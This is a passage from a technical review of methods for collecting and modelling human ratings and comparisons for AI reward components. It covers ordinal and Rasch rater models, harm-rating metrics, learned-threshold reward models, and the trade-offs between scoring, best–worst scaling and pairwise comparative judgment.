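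Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitches hardly helped, and the same listeners can hear much smaller differences when one tone directly follows another, so the limit probably isn't in the ear. Practice helps more. In *Learning in a Unidimensional Absolute Identification Task* (2004), by Rouder, Morey and colleagues, people who practised with line lengths every day for more than a week could then tell 12 to 20 lengths apart. Few annotators get that much training, and harmfulness has no undisputed correct labels to train them on.

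Some evidence about harm comes from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions, nine of which had five ordered answers. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that merging some of these answers gave a better measurement scale. Only the questions about sentiment and respect kept all five. The questions about status, dehumanisation, violence and genocide ended up with two answers each, roughly "yes" and "no". People may be unable to distinguish five degrees of support for genocide, or the corpus may have too few comments in the middle categories to show that they can.

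### Why averages can mislead

The simplest way to combine ratings is to average the category numbers. In *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models* (2018), Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, such as those running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal ratings treated the category numbers as measurements with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce a false difference, hide a real one, or reverse its direction.

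The cumulative logit model shows how this happens. With the first judge's thresholds, texts with latent values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 get average ratings of 3.00, 3.64, 4.20, 4.61 and 4.83. The averages are in the right order, but the step from 0 to 1 adds 0.64 points and the equally large step from 3 to 4 adds only 0.22. A reward component trained on these averages will give similar scores to a very harmful text and an even worse one.

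Averages can also put texts in the wrong order if judges' impressions vary more for one text than for another. Suppose a plain insult has a latent value of 2, a sarcastic threat has a latent value of 2.5, and impressions of the threat are three times as spread out. The insult then averages 4.20 and the threat only 3.75. Because the scale stops at 5, judges who find the threat appalling can't fully offset those who miss the sarcasm and rate it as low as 1. Collecting more ratings would make the wrong order more certain. An ordinal model can correct the order, but only if it lets the amount of noise differ between texts.

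### Correcting for the judge

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates the judges' standards together with the latent values of the items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

$$\log \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

where $P_{nijk}$ is the chance that judge $j$ gives item $n$ a rating of $k$ on criterion $i$. The latent value of the item is $\theta_n$, and $\delta_i$ is higher for criteria on which it is harder to score well. The judge's severity is $\rho_j$, and $\tau_{jk}$ is the same judge's threshold between ratings $k-1$ and $k$. Higher severity here means lower ratings. If the judges are rating harmfulness, the most "severe" judge is therefore the one who sees the least harm.

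The formula compares neighbouring categories, whereas the cumulative model compares all the lower categories with all the higher ones. A threshold is now the point at which two neighbouring ratings are equally likely, after severity and the criterion's difficulty are subtracted from the latent value. These thresholds can be out of order. If the threshold between 3 and 4 is lower than the one between 2 and 3, for example, then 3 is not the most likely rating at any latent value.

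Giving each judge their own thresholds also captures how much of the scale they use. A judge who avoids the ends of the scale has widely spaced thresholds. In the cumulative example above, doubling the first judge's thresholds to −4, −1.4, 1.4 and 4 raises the chance of a 3 from 32% to 58%. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this tendency to avoid the ends "centrality" and measure it by the standard deviation of a judge's thresholds.

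The model works only if the judges' workloads overlap. Suppose one judge rates one batch of texts and a second judge rates another, with no text in both. Adding 1 to the first judge's severity and 1 to the latent value of every text in the first batch leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the first judge is harsher or the first batch is worse.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained judges used seven-point scales to score summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Pairs of judges agreed only moderately, with weighted kappas from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. T5, which had learned from example summaries, was the best language model on raw averages. After the correction, two models that had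 learned from human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. The judges had rated one of these two models unusually harshly and had kept to the middle of the scale.

The correction clearly changes the result, but without an independent measure of quality, we can't tell whether the new ranking is better. Many summaries had ratings from only one judge. The researchers also had to fit the model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate a joint version, so comparisons between sources are valid only if their separate scales share a zero point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

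Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, used the model on ratings that come closer to a single attribute. Veterinary students and practitioners rated, from 1 to 5, how much harm could follow if a claim from a chatbot's answer were wrong and a vet acted on it. Three people rated each of the 4,068 claims. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.467. It was 0.623 when the same kinds of experts answered a yes-or-no question, whether a source supported the claim.

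Kartáč and colleagues interpret severity as sensitivity to potential harm, so a more severe expert gives higher ratings, unlike a harsh judge. The experts were similarly severe, but their thresholds differed substantially. The thresholds were in the right order, except for one pair for one student. The researchers conclude that the experts used the scale differently rather than inconsistently. This is plausible, but ordered thresholds show only that the categories work as steps. Asking the experts to rate the same claims again would test their consistency more directly.

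Kartáč and colleagues average the experts' thresholds to create a standard judge. A claim's combined score is the average rating this judge would give it. At a combined score of 3.43, the judge has a 50% chance of rating the claim 4 or higher. A designer who wants to flag claims that would usually get at least a 4 should therefore set the cut-off at 3.43 rather than 4, which would miss some of them.

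The researchers still had to decide how much worse a 5 is than a 4. They raised each harm rating to the power of 2.426, which makes a 5 count about 50 times as much as a 1. They chose this exponent so that the 5s would carry half the total weight if all five ratings were equally common. Exponents from 1 to 3 gave similar correlations with the experts' combined scores, but the choice could matter more to a system that searches for answers with the lowest total harm.

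### When agreement hides a faulty scale

High agreement between judges doesn't show that a scale's answers form usable steps. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the hate-speech questions with their original answer options. The models agreed closely on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. But the thresholds for violence, dehumanisation and genocide were in no clear order, so the five answers did not form five usable steps.

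All nine models had lower severity than the median human, which in this study means that they marked comments as hateful more readily. The models' ratings still put the comments in nearly the same order as the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Replacing people with these models would therefore change the order of the comments much less than it would change how many exceed a fixed cut-off.

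Correcting for a rater's severity works only to the extent that severity stays the same across items, but the severity of the nine models often varied. All of them saw hate in comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most saw it less readily in comments about gay people. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 differed significantly from what the model's general severity predicted. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the models significantly less likely to flag comments. For one of them, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer nearly halved. A single severity figure for each rater can't remove such differences. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that human severity can also drift over time.

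### Whether higher ratings mean worse harm

The Rasch model places all judges on one latent scale. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) object that people really do perceive harm differently, and that the model treats these differences as error. They instead check the ratings against a reference that marks each item as safe or unsafe. If the ratings track severity, items with higher ratings should be more likely to be marked unsafe in the reference.

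They use two metrics. The first, weighted recall area, measures how well ratings separate unsafe items from safe ones. With $S$ for the rating and $U = 1$ for items that the reference marks as unsafe, it is

$$\text{WRA} = \sum_s P(S = s \mid U = 1)\,P(S < s \mid U = 0)$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a strictly higher rating than a randomly chosen safe one.

The second metric, monotonic precision area, looks at the steps of the scale. Let $p(s)$ be the share of items with rating $s$ that the reference marks as unsafe. For each rating on a scale from 0 to 4, calculate

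$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left[p(s) - \max_{0 \leq j \leq i} p(j)\right]$$

The score is then the sum of the five values divided by 6, the largest possible total, with negative totals counted as zero. Because the formula uses a maximum, once a low rating has a high share of unsafe items, every later rating with a smaller share loses points.

If the shares for ratings 0 to 4 are 10%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 70%, the metric is 0.50. If ratings 1 to 3 all have the same share (10%, 30%, 30%, 30%, 70%), the metric falls to 0.40. If the share drops between ratings 1 and 2 (10%, 50%, 30%, 30%, 70%), the metric is 0.23.

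The metric can be high even when some steps on the scale carry no information. It reaches its maximum of 1 when no low-rated items are unsafe and all high-rated items are, so that the scale works as a single yes-or-no boundary. A scale on which the share of unsafe items rises in even steps from 0% to 100% gets 0.83.

#### Results for AI-generated images

Mishra and colleagues first applied the metrics to ratings of AI-generated images and their prompts. Ordinary people, grouped by ethnicity, age and gender, rated harmfulness from 0 to 4. For the first reference, experts following written guidelines marked each item as safe or unsafe. When several people in a group had rated the same item, the researchers used the group's most common rating, so the results describe groups better than they describe single judges.

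Measured against the expert reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas. The share of items that experts called unsafe did not rise consistently as the East Asian group's rating went from 1 to 3. The Latinx and East Asian groups still separated safe from unsafe items about as well as the others did, but their ratings in the middle of the scale gave little information about severity as the experts defined it.

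How closely each ethnic group tracked the expert reference also depended on the type of harm. For sexual content, the Latinx group's monotonic precision area was 0.34, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 for the other ethnic groups. But for bias, the Latinx and Black groups tracked the reference best. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may reflect these groups' experience of stereotypes.

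For the second reference, the researchers used the ratings of everyone outside the group being tested. They split these ratings into "safe" and "unsafe" at each of the four possible boundaries, then averaged the results. Against this reference, the Black groups had the lowest values on both metrics, although they had not stood out in this way against the experts. A low score therefore shows a mismatch with a particular reference, but doesn't by itself show which side judged the harm badly. People may also differ in what they take "harmful" to mean.

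#### Results for online comments

The second data set contains 107,620 online comments, which people rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. It has no expert reference, so Mishra and colleagues compared each group only with the rest of the crowd. Groups that considered religion important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower monotonic precision areas. People aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores on the two metrics, possibly because the comments came from websites popular with young people, who may know the slang better.

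Kendall's tau, which compares two orders pair by pair, correlated strongly with the weighted recall area in these data but hardly at all with the monotonic precision area. A researcher who reported only tau could therefore miss a flat stretch in the middle of a scale.

Such a stretch gives the designer of a reward component reason to look at the items before trusting the difference between a 1 and a 3. The judges may be choosing almost at random between these ratings, or they may be ordering the items by a kind of severity that the reference leaves out. In the second case, merging the categories would discard the information the designer wanted from a diverse group. Mishra and colleagues recommend inspecting the items and adding qualitative research wherever possible.

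They also warn against using the metrics to exclude groups that respond less to a chosen reference. Instead, they propose selecting the most responsive people within every group. This keeps each group in the data but still favours the members whose judgments are closest to the reference. If the reference is wrong about what harms a group, the selection could remove the people best placed to point out the error.

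### Reward models with learned thresholds

Ordinal regression can also train a reward model directly. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, using comparisons in which people rated how much better or worse one chatbot answer was than another, on a seven-level scale from −3 ("significantly worse") to 3 ("significantly better"). These labels record the strength of an overall preference, so the results are only indirect evidence about single attributes. But the same method could use answers to a question about one attribute, such as "how much more harmful is this text?"

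The reward model gives the two answers scores $r$ and $r'$, and the difference $s = r - r'$ takes the place of the latent value. Six thresholds divide the possible differences into seven levels. For example, the chance that a person picks level 2 is

$$P(\text{level} = 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\zeta_3 - s)}} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\zeta_2 - s)}}$$

where $\zeta_2$ and $\zeta_3$ are the thresholds on either side of that level. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the recorded levels as likely as possible.

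Earlier methods set the spacing by hand. The Llama 2 paper, for instance, tried adding margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the Bradley–Terry model, so that a "significantly better" answer had to outscore the other answer by 3 more units than a "negligibly better" one. Nothing in the data supports these numbers. Learned thresholds remove the need to guess, although the same thresholds still apply to every judge. A judge's harshness matters less when comparing two answers, because a harsh judge marks down both, but judges can still differ in how big a gap they call "significant".

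#### Why the thresholds need a penalty

The data alone may not determine the scale of the thresholds. If the score difference for a pair is 1 and the thresholds around the correct level are 0.5 and 1.5, the model gives that level a probability of 24%. Multiplying all the scores and thresholds by 10 raises the probability to 99%, although every pair stays at the same level. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model puts every training pair at the right level, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together always improves the fit, so no finite solution is best. The Bradley–Terry model likewise has no best finite set of latent values for a judge who never makes a mistake.

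Without a penalty on the thresholds, the thresholds and scores kept growing throughout training. Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds stabilized both. A stronger penalty led to slightly smaller scores, so the penalty helps set the unit of the reward.

#### Mixed benchmark results

The researchers trained three language models on each of two data sets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks, which makes 12 settings. The main version of their method, which forces the thresholds to be symmetric around zero, had the highest average score in seven. In those seven, it beat the best older method by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. In one of the other settings, it was 3.9 points behind. All the training runs used the same random seed, so it is hard to know how many of the smaller differences would appear again with a different seed.

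On one benchmark, the new method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Its average error, measured as the score difference in favour of the worse answer, was also 87% smaller (0.50 compared with 3.83). The error counts are a fair comparison, but the error sizes are harder to interpret because the penalty on the thresholds keeps the new model's scores small. Part of the reduction in error size may come from this smaller scale.

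Afsharrad and colleagues also checked how well the model predicts the level that a person chose. On HelpSteer3 validation data, about 55% of predictions were exactly right and about 85% were within one level. On a HelpSteer2 test set of 448 examples, the figures were only 29.7% and 72.5%. Sampling error on 448 examples is about four percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers also used validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, which can make validation results look slightly better.

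The 72.5% figure is the safer estimate for new data, though it comes from only one data set. A random guess among seven levels would be within one level of the right answer at most 43% of the time. Learning the thresholds during training was important for this result. The best of the older kinds of reward model, with thresholds fitted after training, came within one level on 48.7% of the test examples.

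#### Errors of one level

The researchers corrupted the HelpSteer2 training labels to test robustness to label errors. Moving every label one level up or down at random barely changed the average score on one benchmark (84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels). Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered it to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%, close to guessing.

Part of the reason is that a one-level shift never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" can become "equal" or "better", but not "slightly worse". The shifts also go up as often as down, so they tend to cancel out over many examples. Afsharrad and colleagues call this "systematic shift noise", but it differs from the error of a judge who always errs in the same direction, like the one whose thresholds are all 1 higher. If that judge rates only some of the items, the errors don't cancel out, and using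 one set of thresholds for all judges can't correct them.

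## Which question format gives the most reliable order

A judge who compares two texts doesn't have to decide where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, as they would on a rating scale. But each comparison orders only one pair, and twenty texts form 190 pairs. A fair test of question formats therefore gives each format the same amount of the judges' effort and measures how good the resulting order is. Measuring only the consistency of the answers isn't enough, because a format can make each answer more reliable and still collect less information per minute.

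### Comparing against scoring

In theory, scores should give a more reliable order than comparisons because they contain the same information and more. When someone scores two items, the higher score shows which item they think has more of the attribute.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to one of two versions. One version asked for a number for every item, such as the distance between two cities. The other showed the same items in pairs and asked which number was larger. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons to count errors the same way for both versions.

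| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
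| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks had no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with each other.

In every task, workers made fewer errors when they compared two items than when they scored each one. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first putting a number on each. A worker may not know how many miles Boston and Denver are from New York, but still know that Boston is closer. The researchers counted a tie between two scores as half an error, though, so part of the gap may come from workers who gave both items the same round number.

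Comparing was quicker overall only because workers answered half as many questions; each comparison took longer than each score. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed these data, and its counts imply that a worker who compared search results answered ten questions, while one who scored them answered twenty. That works out at about 10.5 seconds per comparison and 9.3 seconds per score. For taglines, each comparison took about 50 seconds and each score about 34. Ten separate pairs also leave the other 180 pairs of search results unordered, whereas one person's twenty scores order every pair that isn't tied.

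So the more important test combines several people's answers. Shah and colleagues drew five workers at random from each version and estimated the items' values from their answers, using Thurstone's equal-noise model for the comparisons. They repeated this 100 times. For distances, the average Kendall's tau with the true order was 0.55 from comparisons and 0.09 from scores. For pitch it was 0.51 and 0.30, and for spelling mistakes 0.28 and 0.13. The spelling results varied so much between groups of five that a designer with only five judges couldn't count on comparisons giving the better order.

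The study also measured the squared error between the estimates and the true values after rescaling both to the same range. Scores had very slightly lower error than comparisons for spelling mistakes (0.350 compared with 0.358), but comparisons still had clearly lower error for distances. A designer who cares about spacing as well as order may therefore choose a different format from one who cares only about order.

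#### When each format should win

Suppose judges give $n$ answers about $d$ items. If each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, every item gets $n/d$ scores, and averaging them leaves a mean squared error of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons, let $\sigma_o$ be the noise in the judged difference between two items. Shah and colleagues prove that, with enough answers, the best achievable worst-case error lies between

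$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the true values spread out relative to the noise. Both formats improve at the same rate as $n$ grows, so once the budget is large enough, increasing it further doesn't change which one is better. The choice depends on how much noisier scores are than comparisons.

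The two limits are too far apart to give a usable cut-off. Comparisons are certain to give the more reliable order only if scores are at least nine times as noisy, and scores are certain to do so only if they are less than about a seventieth as noisy as comparisons. Almost every real task falls in between, so Shah and colleagues advise designers to try both formats on a few items whose true values they know.

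The reliability of the order also depends on which pairs the judges compare. If only one pair connects two halves of a collection, any error on that pair shifts one whole half relative to the other. In this layout, the upper limit on the total error grows with the cube of the number of items. It grows only with the square if judges compare every pair, or if they compare each item with a small number of others spread across the collection. For large collections, comparing each item with only a few others requires far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair.

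### Best–worst scaling

In best–worst scaling, a judge picks the items with the most and the least of an attribute, usually from a set of four, and these choices are then converted into scores. If the judge picks A as the most and D as the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D. That orders five of the six pairs, all except B and C. With $k$ items, the two choices order $2k - 3$ pairs. With ten items, that would be only 17 of the 45 pairs, and the judge would have to keep all ten items in mind.

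The usual score is simple to calculate. As *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives it, the score of item $i$ is

$$s(i) = \frac{\text{times chosen as most} - \text{times chosen as least}}{\text{times shown}}$$

An item that judges see 80 times, choose as the most 36 times and choose as the least 4 times scores 0.40.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared this format with ratings of how positive or negative English terms are. They used 3,207 terms, about half of them single words and half short phrases such as "nothing wrong". In the rating version, twenty online workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the best–worst version, they made 6,414 random sets of four terms, with each term in eight sets, and ten workers answered each set. Each version produced about 64,000 answers.

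To measure split-half reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly divided the answers into two halves, scored the terms separately from each half, and correlated the two orders. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations. The average was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, a small but statistically significant difference. The gap was larger with fewer answers. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with about three answers per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

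The gap was also larger for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, split-half reliability was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. These phrases probably differ little in how positive they are, so small rating errors can change their order.

However, one best–worst answer takes more work than one rating. Three best–worst answers per term require six choices, still fewer than ten ratings, but the judge has to read twelve terms, counting repeats, instead of ten. The extra reading hardly matters for single words. With chatbot answers several paragraphs long, reading takes most of the time, so the saving would probably disappear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure mental effort, so their result applies to the number of answers, not hours of work.

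The split-half figures probably also overstate the reliability of best–worst scaling somewhat, because both halves of the data came from the same sets of four terms. If a term shares its sets with very positive words, it will score too low in both halves, and this shared error will raise the correlation. Using new sets for the second half would give a stricter test.

The results for the difficult phrases are another reason for caution. The two formats' scores had a correlation of 0.93 across all 3,207 terms but hardly correlated for these 83 phrases. Given the split-half figures, the correlation for the phrases should have been about 0.5 if noise were the only source of disagreement. The unlucky choice of terms shown alongside them could explain part of this, but people may also judge "nothing wrong" differently when it appears next to "wonderful" than when it appears alone.

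Researchers have since used best–worst questions on longer items. For example, *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) used them to order whole tweets by the strength of one emotion.

### Comparative judgment in schools

Educational researchers have the most experience with large sets of comparisons. In comparative judgment, teachers or examiners see two pieces of student work at a time and choose the better one. Researchers then usually fit the Bradley–Terry model to these choices. The judges often compare essays on overall quality, which combines argument, style, accuracy and more. This is broader than most reward components, so the results are only a rough guide to how many comparisons a single attribute needs.

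The usual measure of success is scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation in the items' scores that comes from real differences between them:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

$SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated latent values, and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. In a 2009 trial with student portfolios, the standard deviation was almost 3 and the typical standard error was 0.67, which gives an SSR of about 0.95. SSR does not measure whether the judges used the intended attribute, so it could be just as high if they all rewarded neat presentation.

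*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reviews the evidence on how many comparisons researchers need. An earlier meta-analysis of 49 educational assessments (Verhavert and colleagues, 2019) found that a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and an SSR of 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Since each comparison involves two items, 100 essays need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90.

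Kinnear and colleagues collected 101 data sets, about a quarter of them from outside education. For the 64 in which pairs weren't chosen adaptively, they randomly split the judges into two groups, fitted the model to each group and correlated the scores. In 32 of the 35 cases where one group's SSR was above 0.8, the two groups' scores correlated above 0.7. They therefore recommend aiming for an SSR of 0.8 rather than the customary 0.7, and collecting at least 20 comparisons per item, which means 1,000 for 100 items because each comparison involves two items.

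These numbers are averages over very different tasks. The number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in SSR. In three studies where ordinary people chose between samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza, SSR stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. People like different foods, so there may have been no single order to find. If so, ordering samples by one attribute, such as sweetness, might take far fewer comparisons.

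SSR can also be too high when judges use different orders (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2021, *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*). The Bradley–Terry model treats every answer as independent evidence about one shared order, so its standard errors are too small when a few judges with different orders each answer many questions. In one data set that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, with nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 but the correlation between two halves of the group was only 0.26. That correlation is imprecise because there were so few judges, but it is still a reason not to rely on SSR for an attribute that people interpret differently, such as harmfulness.

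### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Comparing a brilliant essay with a terrible one provides little information, because the result is predictable. Adaptive comparative judgment therefore uses earlier answers to choose pairs that seem close in quality. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 teachers and examiners.

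Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment argued that adaptive pairing itself can produce such figures. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) describes simulations in which SSR rose above 0.8 even when the answers were random.

For example, suppose all essays are equally good and the judges flip coins. By luck, some essays win their early comparisons and others lose. The algorithm sorts them into a top, a middle and a bottom group, and mostly pairs essays from the same group or neighbouring ones. If the top group has beaten the middle one by 2 to 1, and the middle group has beaten the bottom one by 2 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds, giving 4 to 1 for the top group against the bottom one. Direct comparisons between top and bottom would soon show that the real odds are even, but the algorithm avoids those pairs because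 its estimates imply that they would add little information. The estimated values therefore spread out, which increases $SD^2$ and raises SSR.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for this inflation in real judgments of English essays by 16-year-olds. Their adaptive study had an SSR of 0.97. They also had judges compare every pair in a subset of the essays, to estimate how far the adaptive method had stretched the scale. In the final published analysis, correcting for the stretching lowered the SSR to 0.84. A separate study with random pairs had an SSR of only 0.72, yet its scores correlated slightly better with examiners' marks than the adaptive study's did.

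#### The replies

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Kimbell, 2022) gives the perspective of the project that developed the adaptive system. The project's 2009 trial, which had an SSR of 0.95, paired portfolios whose estimated odds were about 2 to 1. Kimbell accepts that the original system could inflate SSR. When two groups of judges used it to rank the same International Baccalaureate essays, SSR was 0.95, but the two orders correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, so the problem doesn't affect every subject equally.

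Rangel-Smith and Lynch, whose 2018 report Kimbell summarises, simulated different versions of the system and found that inflation was worst in the early rounds and with inconsistent judges. They recommended a wider gap between paired items, so that the stronger item would be expected to win at least about 82% of the time instead of 67%. They also advised against trusting SSR before 15 rounds. Kimbell reports that Bramley found these settings sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble.

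Adaptive pairing may be worthwhile when judges are highly consistent. In the simulations, it then reached the same true reliability about ten rounds earlier than random pairing. But Bramley thought a much lower level of consistency was realistic, and the benefit is smaller at that level. Adaptive pairing may also distort more than the reliability figure. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that it can bias the estimated values enough to affect the order of items, and that current corrections don't solve this.

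In *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025) simulated an adaptive method that stops once the standard errors are small enough, with limits between 0.30 and 0.40. This rule controls the $MSE$ in the SSR formula, but doesn't directly prevent the estimates from spreading too far apart. Adaptive studies therefore also need two independent groups of judges, so that researchers can check whether both produce the same order. The same applies to reward learning systems that use earlier answers to choose the next question.

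### Comparisons and marks for the same effort

Comparative judgment uses many judgments per essay, while ordinary exam marking often uses one. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tried to separate the effect of comparing essays from the effect of having more judgments. They used 150 essays from the same exam, for which they had comparisons as well as marks from 17 examiners. They judged each set of scores by how well it predicted the students' results in other English assessments.

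A comparison took 3.5 minutes on average, or 1.75 minutes per essay. With 13.4 random comparisons for each essay, the total was about 23 minutes per essay. Marking an essay took roughly 7 minutes, so comparing took about as long as having three examiners mark it. But the comparisons predicted the other results only about as well as the average of two marks did. Two marks predicted them better after a statistical correction for each examiner's severity.

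The software recorded the comparison times exactly, but the marking time is an estimate from a questionnaire in which examiners chose between broad ranges. Even a large error in that estimate wouldn't change the conclusion, because marking would have to take nearly 12 minutes per essay before two marks took as long as the comparisons.

Benton and Gallacher also replaced every real comparison with an artificial one. They counted whichever essay an examiner had marked higher as the winner and broke ties at random. Scores from these artificial comparisons predicted the other results about as well as scores from the real ones, so seeing two essays side by side had no measurable benefit of its own.

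Shah and colleagues had found the opposite when they turned scores into comparisons, probably because the judges and the scale were different. Benton and Gallacher's examiners used a detailed marking scheme, while most Mechanical Turk workers have little practice at estimating distances in miles. If comparisons help mainly because people don't have to use an unfamiliar scale, training and clear examples could make ratings about as reliable. But this explanation comes from comparing two very different studies, neither of which varied the judges' training.

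### When ratings and comparisons conflict

The choice of format can also change which item ranks higher. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model, from 1 to 7, and separately choose the better of two answers or call them equal. They then checked whether the ratings and choices agreed on 500 pairs.

Ratings and direct choices agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. The paper describes the rest as contradictory, but most of these, 45% of all pairs, had a tie in one format and a winner in the other. In 14.2% of pairs, the ratings favoured one answer and the direct choice favoured the other. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

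That is still a lot of reversals, but the format may not have caused all of them. Bansal and colleagues collected the ratings and choices independently, so ordinary disagreement between people could explain some. In a separate check on direct choices, one person agreed with the combined answer of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side said "equal". Having the same people use both formats, and repeat each one, would show how much disagreement the format adds.

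The judges were also assessing overall quality, including accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. In one example, judges who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while judges who rated the answers marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The two formats seem to have drawn attention to different attributes. Asking about harmfulness alone makes this less likely, though judges could still focus on different kinds of harm.

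The conflict also appeared when trained systems were evaluated. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using judgments from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with answers from a reference model, the comparison-trained system won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained one 39.2%, against 33.9% for the original chatbot. When people rated the answers instead, the two systems performed about equally, with gains of 4.3 and 5 points. A designer who trains and tests with the same format could therefore overestimate how much a reward component has improved.

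### Choosing a format

The table shows how much work three designs need for 100 items. The best–worst and rating designs had about the same split-half reliability in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study. The number of comparisons is what Kinnear and colleagues recommend, but their recommendation is based on other tasks and a different measure, so it doesn't guarantee the same reliability.

| Design | Questions | Choices | Items read, counting repeats |
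|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ratings per item | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 best–worst questions per item | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 20 comparisons per item | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Best–worst scaling is a good default for words, short sentences and simple images, especially when the budget allows only a few answers per item. The sentiment study is the most direct evidence for a single attribute. In that study, best–worst scaling's advantage over ratings was largest on difficult phrases, although both formats were less reliable on those phrases.

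Long texts take more time to read than to judge, so a few ratings per text will likely take less time than comparisons if trained judges are available and share enough texts to correct for differences in how harshly they rate. Untrained judges who have no feel for the scale will probably do better with comparisons, even though they must read each text more times. Comparisons are probably also better for physical attributes that people can see or hear but can't easily put a number on. For a robot's distance from a laptop, a person may be able to produce a whole feature trace by hand, which yields far more ordered pairs per minute than any of these question formats.

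An order isn't enough if, for example, a designer wants a chatbot to refuse any request above a certain level of harm. Comparisons can't show where that level lies, because even the most harmful text in a collection may be fairly mild. One solution is to use comparisons or best–worst questions for the order, then ask judges to rate a few texts from different parts of that order.

Before spending the whole budget, a designer can give similar groups of judges an hour with each format, using items whose order is already known, and use Kendall's tau to compare how closely each format's order matches the known one. If the order isn't known, the designer can at least have two independent groups use each format and check how closely their orders agree.

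## Agreement with oneself and with other judges

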